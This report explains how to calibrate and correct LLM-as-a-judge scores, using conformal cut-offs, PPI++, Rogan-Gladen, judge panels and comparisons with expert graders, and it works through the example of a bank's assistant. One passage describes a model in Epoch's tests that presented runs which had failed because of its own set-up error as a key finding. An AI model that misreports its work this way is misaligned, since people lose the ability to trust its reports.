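| Above 0.62 | Pass | Automatic pass |
| 0.38 to 0.62 | Pass and fail | A person decides |
| Below 0.38 | Fail | Automatic fail |

The method works because a new answer from the same source as the 200 is equally likely to take any place when all 201 are ranked from least to most surprising. The chance that it is no more surprising than the 181st of the original 200 is therefore at least 181 in 201, or just over 90%, even if the logistic curve is a poor fit. The bank needs a separate set of labels to set the cut-off. The curve would match the answers it was fitted on too closely, so reusing them would make the cut-off too small.

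With a more accurate score, the cut-off can fall below 0.5. At 0.3, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of approval keeps neither label, and HCAT also sends it for human review.

The earlier answer with the doubtful exemption had a groundedness of 0.70 and therefore a 73% chance of approval. HCAT would pass it automatically. Calibration shows the bank how often people approve of answers with that score, but it does not recover the detail lost in averaging.

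### The limits of the 90% guarantee

The 90% applies to all answers, including those that keep both labels. Answers that keep both labels always include the true one, so they count as correct even though the program has made no decision. If 20% of answers keep both labels and coverage is exactly 90%, then answers with a single, correct label make up 70% of the total. The automatic verdicts are therefore right 0.70 / 0.80 of the time, or 87.5%.

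In the bank's full run of 10,000 questions, people would review 2,000 answers, and about 1,000 of the 8,000 automatic verdicts would be wrong. If half the answers kept both labels, the accuracy of the automatic verdicts would drop to 80%. Empty sets raise accuracy instead. If 8% of answers kept neither label and the rest kept one, about 98% of the automatic verdicts would be right. A bank that wants a guarantee on the automatic verdicts themselves needs a different method, selective evaluation.

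The errors may also fall mostly on bad answers. Suppose 75% of answers are good, as in the bank's labelled sample. HCAT would reach 90% overall if its sets contained the true label for 98% of good answers but only 66% of bad ones. Of the 1,000 wrong verdicts, 150 would be good answers that failed and 850 bad answers that passed. The bank could calculate a separate cut-off from bad answers alone, but its second calibration set contains only about 50 of them.

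The guarantee can hold even if the score carries no information. If 92% of the assistant's answers are good and every answer gets the same score, the first stage would give each answer a 92% chance of approval. The second would set a cut-off of 0.08 and keep only "pass" every time. The result would be right 92% of the time, which satisfies the guarantee, but every bad answer would pass and Youden's J would be 0.

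The 90% is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With 200 labels, the true rate for any particular cut-off will usually lie between about 86% and 94%. The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the labelled ones, so it no longer applies if the bank calibrates HCAT on one version of the assistant and then uses it on a version that makes different mistakes.

### How well the scores detect errors

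HCAT's usefulness therefore depends on whether its scores separate good answers from bad ones. Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate their method with plots but report no measured error rates. Later tests of similar scores raise concerns.

One weakness of embedding models is that they often fail to distinguish between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 models could distinguish texts by their numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and on four-digit whole numbers they did about as well as guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. An answer that gives a fee of £1,520 instead of £1,250 could therefore score almost as well as the correct one. For questions like this, the bank would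 do better to check the amount with an exact match.

Negation can cause the same trouble. A sentence and its denial, such as the earlier pair about waiving a fee, may have similar vectors. An entailment model should do better because it is trained to recognise contradictions.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested embedding similarity and entailment together with conformal prediction. He combined three scores: the answer's similarity to the retrieved documents, the weakest entailment score among its sentences, and the share of its words with no close match in the documents. He set each cut-off using only answers that contained hallucinations, so that the system would flag about 95% of such answers. This avoids a guarantee that holds mainly for good answers.

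| Dataset | Source of the errors | Bad answers flagged | Good answers wrongly flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% | 0.96 |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% | 0.47 |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 0.07 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% | −0.05 |

The method reached roughly its 95% target on every dataset, but was almost useless on two of them. On HaluEval it flagged every good answer, and it still flagged 90% of them when the target was lowered to 80%. It worked well only where Sinha had created the errors by swapping answers. The bank should therefore calibrate on mistakes its assistant has made, because artificial errors may be much easier to detect.

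Sinha's explanation is that older models often invented facts unrelated to the source, while ChatGPT's errors stayed close to it. He read 30 examples from HaluEval and found that 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. He expects similarity scores to become less useful as models improve, but all the models he tested are now old. The WikiBio figure is also imprecise because only about 19 of the 238 texts were free of hallucinations.

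HCAT's first calibration stage would not have solved the problem, because a logistic or isotonic curve never puts a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. If good and bad answers have the same range of scores before calibration, their scores will still overlap afterwards.

A model judge did much better. On HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 7% of good answers and caught 67% of bad ones, for a J of 0.60. The similarity method caught far more of the bad answers, but it still wrongly flagged about 78% of the good ones when Sinha lowered its target to 67% to match the judge. A combination of entailment models did better than the other similarity methods, wrongly flagging 57% of good answers at 93% coverage. The judge missed a third of the hallucinations, but its verdicts contained information that the similarity scores lacked.

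### Calibrating model judges

The argument for calibration also holds without embeddings, since testers can apply both of HCAT's stages to a model judge's score instead. This is somewhat less transparent but gives a better signal. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), for example, uses split conformal prediction to put intervals around model judges' ratings.

Researchers at Wells Fargo, the US bank where two of the HCAT researchers worked, have also used model judges. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to predict which of ten judges will be reliable for each answer. The system picks the most promising judges and gives more weight to those predicted to be right. On the groundedness of retrieval-augmented answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the simple average of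 all ten.

The gain over a single judge was modest and required human-labelled training data. Some of what the system learned did not carry over to new subject areas, so labels from public datasets may not be enough for the bank's contracts. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that calibrating the judges' scores sometimes brought them closer to the human scores and sometimes amplified their bias.

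### Correcting bias by group

An overall correction can fail when a judge is too generous to some answers and too harsh on others. Suppose the bank's judge gives many answers an 80% chance of approval, and people do approve of 80% of them. An ordinary calibration curve would leave that figure unchanged. But if a quarter of those answers quote an amount of money, people might approve of only 65% of that quarter and 85% of the rest. The judge would then be 15 points too generous on the answers where a mistake could cost a customer money.

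Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within each group as well as overall. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that choose the better of two answers. For a group g, the bias is the largest average error in any band of confidence:

bias(g) = max over bands I of |E[Y − f(X) | X in g, f(X) in I]|

X is a comparison, f(X) is the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, and Y is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. E is the average. Assessing each band separately prevents overconfidence in one from cancelling underconfidence in another.

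The method, CallM, prompts the judge once for its confidence and then corrects it. It embeds both answers and subtracts one vector from the other, which removes much of what the answers have in common. An algorithm then uses human labels to search for groups of comparisons where the judge's confidence is consistently wrong, and adjusts it. Testers do not have to name the groups in advance.

CallM uses information about the answers as well as the judge's confidence, so it can change their order, which a logistic curve cannot do, and make the judge more accurate. The researchers prove that accuracy will rise if, on the verdicts that change, the new confidence is far enough from 50% to outweigh any remaining calibration error.

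Across five datasets, CallM's median reduction in error was about 64% for bias towards an answer's position, 60% for bias related to length and 46% for bias related to the judge's own model family. The best reductions from other methods were about 36%, 22% and 31%. CallM's accuracy was an average of 4.6 percentage points higher than the uncorrected judge's. Naming the groups reduced the remaining length error by about a third on average.

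The benefits were largest where there were many labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a safety dataset with 73,900 comparisons, but 13.4% on MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons. CallM's accuracy on MT-Bench only equalled that of the best alternative. Errors in the human labels carry over into the correction, and a bias can survive if the embeddings do not capture the pattern behind it.

CallM could help the bank choose between two versions of its assistant, but its developers have not yet extended it to pass or fail verdicts on single answers. The bank's 400 labels would also provide only a few per group if it had many groups to correct. If people approved of 75% of about eight labelled answers for one document type, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points, as large as the bias in the example about amounts of money.

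## How a small human sample corrects an automated score

The bank's 400 labels are too few to correct the judge within many groups, but they are enough to correct its overall score. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 unlabelled answers and passes 80% of them. The bank can use its labels to estimate what share people would have approved, and the choice of method affects both the estimate and its margin of error.

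### Why the judge's pass rate is biased

A judge's passes include good answers that it recognised and bad answers that it missed. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate p will on average be

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The bank's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge would pass 62.5% of the assistant's answers if half were good, and about 92% if 95% were good. Its pass rate matches the true share of good answers only when that share is about 86%, because wrong passes and wrong fails are then equal.

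With 10,000 answers, the usual 95% margin of error on the judge's score is 0.8 points, but that margin accounts only for the random choice of test questions. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 answers per run. The usual interval around the judge's score almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

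### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the equation to find θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J. For the bank, the result is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 76.9%.

The formula can give impossible estimates. If the judge had passed all 10,000 answers, the estimate would be 108%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a real case in which a judge found no defects in a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions, although people confirmed 23. The formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less. Adjusting the judge's score could not have recovered those defects, so the testers needed people to find them.

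### Prediction-powered inference and PPI++

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It measures the average gap between people and the judge on the labelled answers and adds this to the judge's score on the rest:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human − judge) on the labelled ones

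On the 400 labelled answers, people passed 75% and the judge passed 78.75%, a gap of −3.75 points. Adding this gap to 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 76.25%. The same calculation works for ratings from 1 to 5, because it needs only the average difference between the human and judge scores.

PPI++ is a tuned version that gives the judge more or less weight depending on how well its verdicts track people's:

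estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled ones)

If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the judge. If λ is 1, it is the same as ordinary PPI. With n unlabelled and m labelled answers, the value that gives the smallest margin of error is

λ = n / (n + m) × covariance(human, judge) / variance(judge)

For pass or fail verdicts, the covariance divided by the variance equals the human approval rate for answers the judge passed minus the rate for answers it failed. People approved 285 of the 315 answers that the judge passed (90.5%) and 15 of the 85 that it failed (17.6%), a difference of 73 percentage points, or 0.73. Multiplying 0.73 by 10,000 / 10,400 gives a λ of 0.70. The judge's pass rate was 1.25 points higher on the unlabelled answers than on the labelled ones, so PPI++ adds 0.70 × 1.25 points to the human average of 75%, which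 gives 75.9%.

### Removing bias without gaining precision

Rogan-Gladen fits the same pattern. Its estimate is also 75% plus a multiple of that 1.25-point difference, but the multiple is 1/J, or 1.54.

| Method | Multiple of the 1.25-point difference | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 75.0% | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.70 | 75.9% | ±3.1 points |
| PPI | 1 | 76.3% | ±3.4 points |
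| Rogan-Gladen | 1.54 | 76.9% | ±4.5 points |

All four methods estimate the right quantity, but Rogan-Gladen has a wider margin of error than the human labels alone. If the bank drew its 400 answers at random, the 1.25-point difference is mostly due to chance, because the sample happened to include a few more answers that the judge marks as failing. PPI++ adjusts the human average by the amount that this kind of chance difference would normally shift it. Rogan-Gladen treats the difference as a real change in quality that the judge's errors have shrunk, so it enlarges both the difference and the chance variation in it.

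Rogan-Gladen also makes less use of the labels. It estimates the judge's error rates from them but does not use the 75% approval rate that people gave a random sample. Only 100 of the labelled answers were bad, so the estimate of specificity is rough. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the margin would drop only from 4.5 points to 4.3.

With a better judge, one with a specificity of 0.80, the bank's Rogan-Gladen margin would be about 3.8 points, smaller than for human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the method to beat human labels alone, even at a true pass rate of 50%, where it has its greatest advantage. None of the seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was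 good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

### Random samples and unbalanced samples

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods when the labelled answers are drawn at random. They proved that, given enough data and pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best tuning is as precise as any standard method can be, followed by ordinary PPI and then Rogan-Gladen.

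They then simulated tests of 2,000 answers in which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. The judges had sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8, and the true pass rate ranged from 10% to 90%. Over 1,000 runs of each combination, the corrected intervals generally contained the true rate about as often as they should, while the intervals around the judge's raw score often missed it. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When both were 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

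Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random tenth of the votes as labelled and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

These judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The labelled tenth contained only 41 to 49 votes, and a simple interval from those votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. So although PPI++ was the best way to use the judges, the testers would apparently have done as well with the human votes alone.

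Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because calibration sets are often not random samples. A team may collect labels once, include extra bad answers to study the judge's mistakes, and use the same set for months. If the bank had labelled 200 good and 200 bad answers, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have passed 62.5% of them. Rogan-Gladen would still give 76.9% for the full run, but PPI would give 67.5% and PPI++ 61.7%. In a simulation with a true pass rate of 50%, Lee and colleagues varied the share of good answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

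That advantage depends on the judge making each kind of error at the same rate in both sets. If the extra bad answers are unusually obvious, the judge will seem better at catching bad answers than it is, and Rogan-Gladen will be wrong too. The bank can avoid the problem by drawing its 400 answers at random from the run it wants to score and using PPI++. If the bank has only an older or unbalanced set, Rogan-Gladen is safer, provided the bank can check that the judge's error rates are the same in the new run.

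### Weak judges and few labels

The correlation between human and judge verdicts, ρ, determines how much PPI++ can help. Compared with human labels alone, it can reduce the margin of error by at most

1 − √(1 − ρ²)

For the bank, ρ² is 0.47, so the limit is 27%, and the actual reduction from 4.2 to 3.1 points is close to that. *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the comparison of model judges with workers' ratings, found a ρ² of at most 0.085. The limit there was about 4%, and the tuned correction changed the spread of the estimates by between −4% and +2%. A constant fitted to the human ratings also removed the average bias about as well as calibrated judge scores did, so showing that calibration removed the bias does not show that the judge contributed anything.

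Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using in a correction if ρ² is at least 0.4 and is too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not produce corrected statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. When labels are few, λ is itself a rough estimate, so the software pulls it towards a more stable value.

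A low J is the warning sign for Rogan-Gladen. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions by a small model, Gemma 3 12B. The judge's J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The formula divides by J, so the corrected score is almost undetermined when J could be zero. PPI++ is less affected because λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, which moves the estimate back towards the human average. Fiedler still recommends treating every estimate from such a judge with more caution, and warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model apply to another.

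Another approach is to cap the judge's error rates at a plausible level. Maximum likelihood estimation treats the true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity as unknowns and finds the combination that best explains both the 400 labelled answers and the judge's verdicts on the other 10,000. With enough data this is as precise as PPI++, but with few labels the estimated error rates may be far from the truth.

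Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit this search in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use the labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate, a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, and consider only values within those ranges. For the bank, specificity would have to lie between about 0.64 and 0.75, and sensitivity between about 0.93 and 0.96. With fewer labels, the ranges would be wider.

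The method reduced mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, by up to about 9% on a dataset of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot replies. Adding a tenth more labels would have roughly the same benefit. Judges may be more reliable on some answers than on others, so Shen and colleagues tried grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately. This reduced the error by up to about 30% on the unsafe replies, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

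The method introduces some bias. A 75% range will miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time, and the estimate then moves in the wrong direction. Shen and colleagues show that a small bias can be worth accepting when it brings a larger reduction in random error. But their proofs cover limits fixed in advance, not ranges estimated from the same labels, so the method has less theoretical support than PPI++. It makes most sense for a team with a few dozen labels and no way to get more.

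### Panels of judges

Testers can also try to raise the correlation with human judgments by combining several judges and using the panel's score in PPI or PPI++ instead of a single judge's verdict. This would help a great deal if the judges made unrelated mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they do not. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence supported, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The correct label for each of 1,000 pairs was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' mistakes were correlated and converted this into a number of independent votes:

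effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for nine independent judges. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

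A majority vote gives every judge the same weight, but a tester can use human labels to estimate how much weight each one deserves. If the labels show that a judge is right on only 30% of two-way choices, the tester can reverse its verdicts, which makes it as informative as a judge that is right on 70%. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, therefore argues against keeping only the most accurate judges.

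Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with their top three, five or ten members on four benchmarks. Before calibration, the smaller panels were often better. On JudgeBench, for example, the top five chose the right answer 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the full panel. After Li calibrated the panels' probabilities with labels, the full panel had the lower log loss in 11 of 12 comparisons. Log loss penalises a forecast more the less probability it gave to the right answer.

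These results need checking before anyone relies on them. The calibrated full panel had a log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, which is possible only if it got at least 97% of the pairs right. The panel was 74% accurate before calibration, and adjusting its confidence would not normally raise accuracy that much. If the correct answer usually had the same label in the data, the calibration could have learned that from the labels alone. As in the study of workers' ratings, a comparison with a constant prediction would show how much the judges contributed.

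A larger panel also needs more labels, although how many more depends on how the tester combines the verdicts. Seven judges that each return pass or fail can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, and each extra judge doubles that number. If the tester estimates a separate human approval rate for every pattern, 400 labels provide only about three per pattern on average. A weighted sum of the verdicts requires estimating only one weight per judge and a constant.

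In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) tested both approaches with seven judges on four benchmarks. Simple combinations, such as averages and weighted sums, had a lower error than the full table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table did better on data constructed so that the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts. With 16 labels, 77% of new cases had a pattern of verdicts that appeared in none of the labelled cases. With 512 labels, none did, and the table's mean squared error had dropped from 0.224 to 0.061.

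Real judges rarely seem to combine in such complicated ways. Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with a strong single judge, a simple average and one or two weighted combinations, and adding complexity only if it improves results on separate labels. The bank would have to split its 400 labels between choosing judges, fitting weights and checking the result. It should also set some aside to correct the final score, for the same reason that HCAT sets its cut-off on separate labels.

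### What to report

The bank could report that the judge passed 80.0% of 10,000 answers, and that the estimated human pass rate after correction with PPI++ is 75.9%, with a 95% interval from 72.7% to 79.0%. It could add that the correction uses 400 human labels on answers drawn at random from the same run. Readers can see that the correction matters because the judge's raw score lies outside the interval.

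Few reports give this much detail. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which gave any statistics. In draft guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST now ask testers to report confidence intervals and take steps to reduce judges' errors.

An automated score still needs correcting even when the judge closely agrees with people. Arawjo shows how a real judge with "substantial agreement" could have led researchers to publish a false difference that looked highly significant. If a judge slightly favours one system's style, scoring more answers makes the false difference look more certain. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

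The interval must include uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as chance in the choice of questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used a judge to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs taken from peer reviews were similar. It reports that the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so readers can see how small the calibration set was. It calculated the interval by redrawing both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times and applying Rogan-Gladen each time. It redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper may resemble each other. The bank should likewise redraw whole documents if it has several questions about each one.

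Even a properly calculated interval may be too wide to show whether two conditions differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to two experimental conditions, and the interval for the difference between them ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. More calibration data would have narrowed it, but the result would still have depended on whether error rates measured on 288 audited cases also applied to a different set of 300.

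A report should therefore state who gave the calibration labels, when, on which version of the assistant, and how the testers chose the answers to label. It should also say whether anyone used the same labels to write the judge's instructions, since Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely keep the labels used for writing instructions separate from those used for calibration.

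## The case for keeping experts on the checks they do better

A corrected pass rate gives the bank a good estimate of how many answers people would approve, but it does not show which answers are bad or how much harm they could do. Suppose an employee asks how to close a dead customer's account. The assistant correctly lists the documents the family must bring, and the judge passes the answer because the rubric requires that list. An experienced branch manager would notice that the assistant also told staff to freeze a joint account, which could leave the widow unable to pay her rent.

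People who want to keep experts in testing argue that practitioners recognise some qualities that nobody has managed to write into a rubric, and that mistakes involving these qualities are often the most serious. They can accept an automated judge for routine scoring but want experts on particular checks. The evidence for their claim is much better for some of these checks than for others.

### Whole pieces of professional work

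Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier parts of the rubric.

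In one failure that would be easy to miss, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The report might have passed a checklist that required a clear finding supported by data, but someone who runs such experiments would suspect the set-up.

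*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on another test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

This does not prove that people grade better than machines. The index covers different tasks, so the contrast may come from the tasks rather than the graders. All the work tasks also come from one organisation.

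The Remote Labor Index also relies on people to judge finished work. They compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. These figures don't show whether an automated judge would have reached the same verdicts.

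Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *EuroExec*. They recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on cases from their careers in Europe. One question might involve a German company that has to consult its works council before changing employees' jobs. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do.

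Six models answered the questions. Two experts assessed each answer separately, without knowing which model had written it. They gave it marks from 1 to 5 for domain knowledge, local fit, reasoning, communication and practicality, went through the checklist, and ranked all six answers. This took about five hours per expert per question, and more than 4,000 hours in total. An answer counted as solving the task if its average mark was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist.

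By that standard, Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the other four models solved between 18% and 34%. On a subset of 33 questions, human experts solved 92.4%. These results probably overstate the gap between experts and models, for two reasons. First, the experts had to rewrite each question until a weaker model failed it, which took about 30 attempts on average. Second, the people who answered the 33 questions had also written the checklists for them, so they knew what the graders would look for.

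Arnal and colleagues then gave the same three assessments to an LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, which ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did.

| Model | Experts' average mark | Judge's average mark | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
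| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge's rankings of the answers to each question also matched individual experts' rankings more closely than the experts' rankings matched each other. The rank correlation was about 0.5 between the judge and an expert, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts.

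Arnal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no automatic measure can match human evaluation on such tasks. Their main complaint is that the judge scores the best models too high and the worst too low. On the checklist, for example, it nearly tripled Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, from 3.5 points to 9.9. That would matter to a buyer deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price.

But the judge's exaggeration is regular, and calibration can fix that kind of error. A straight line fitted so that the judge's average marks for the top and bottom models match the experts' also brings its averages for the other four models within 0.16 points of the experts'. EuroExec therefore supports calibrating a judge on a sample of expert marks at least as strongly as having experts mark everything. The older word-overlap metrics did much worse. ROUGE gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same score on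 a subset of the questions, although the experts clearly preferred Fable 5.

Automated judges can also pull marks towards the middle. *AI与人* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study led by the University of Cambridge in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The models chose the same degree class as the examiners only about half the time. They took a few points off essays that examiners had given 75 and added a few to essays at 50. They were most accurate between 50 and 60 and least reliable on excellent and weak work, where a mark matters most.

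All three also gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Their marks hardly changed when the researchers resubmitted the same essay, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. The newspaper doesn't report how often two examiners would agree on the degree class, so it is hard to judge how bad a match rate of one half is.

### Local and social context

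Experts may also apply knowledge of a place and its people that a general-purpose model does not. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Rwanda, where community health workers with limited training provide much of the basic care. The health workers had recorded questions about typical patients, and local clinicians and five language models had answered them.

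Six general practitioners from a Rwandan district hospital, each with three to five years of experience, assessed the answers to 524 of these questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They worked in two groups, each with two markers and a supervisor. The markers first worked alone, then discussed any marks that differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the markers could not resolve these differences.

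Each answer received a mark from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Five covered general quality: agreement with medical consensus, comprehension of the question, recall of relevant knowledge, logical reasoning and clear communication. Two covered irrelevant content and the omission of important information, and two covered the severity and likelihood of any harm. The last two were understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* that these two came out of consultations with local organisations, which adapted a rubric Google had developed for medical answers.

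Five judges marked the same answers using the same rubric, four examples of human marks and an instruction to ignore length. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected mark was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

| | Odds of a higher mark, compared with clinicians | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Odds of a higher mark for a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
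| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.88 | 4 | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | Above 1 | 3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.81 | 1 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | Above 1 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | 1 | | 1.20 |

A number above 1 in the first column of figures means the judge was more generous than the clinicians. A number above 1 in the last column means the rater gave longer answers higher marks, with the effect measured per standard deviation of length. Gemini was too generous on 8 of the 11 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. Combining judges helped a little. The best weighted panel matched the clinicians on five criteria, while a simple average of all five judges matched them on one.

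Every judge and panel failed on demographic bias. The judges gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect mark, although the clinicians found some of them biased. The judges did not fail in the same way on local context, so general ignorance of Rwanda does not explain the problem. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient on irrelevant content, but they were better at noticing when something important was missing.

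The bank could correct some failures like these but not others. Gemini's scores are too high on average, and a few hundred human labels would show by how much. If a judge gives every answer full marks for fairness, calibration could correct the average score but could not identify the biased answers, because every answer has the same score. If the bank worries that its assistant gives worse advice about customers with foreign documents, people who know those customers should read the answers.

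How closely the judges matched the clinicians also depended on the language. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's marks were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, while GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. The panels were more stable.

The clinicians were paid about $9.17 per answer. The most expensive judge, Claude, cost about $0.118 per answer in English and $0.122 in Kinyarwanda, roughly a seventy-fifth as much. At these rates, the bank would pay about $92,000 for people to assess 10,000 answers and $1,200 for Claude to do so. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, paying people to check all the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' rate.

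The judges had no Rwandan clinical guidelines, and Williams and colleagues did not try to refine the prompt. They accept that a better prompt could narrow the gap. All five judges are models from 2025, so the result on demographic bias needs repeating with current ones. Until then, a tester has little reason to assume that a judge can detect this kind of bias.

### Clinical texts in three scoring formats

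A judge that does well in one format may do badly in another. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six judges with clinical experts on four sets of German texts from the University Hospital Essen. They used only open-weight models, because European privacy law makes it hard for a hospital to send patient data to an outside company.

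They then asked what would have happened if a judge had replaced the expert panel. For each format, they chose one of the judges that had agreed most closely with the experts.

| Format | Texts | Experts | Effect of using the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for each criterion | 105 summaries of medical reports and 97 of nursing records | At least three per text | 57.2% of marks changed |
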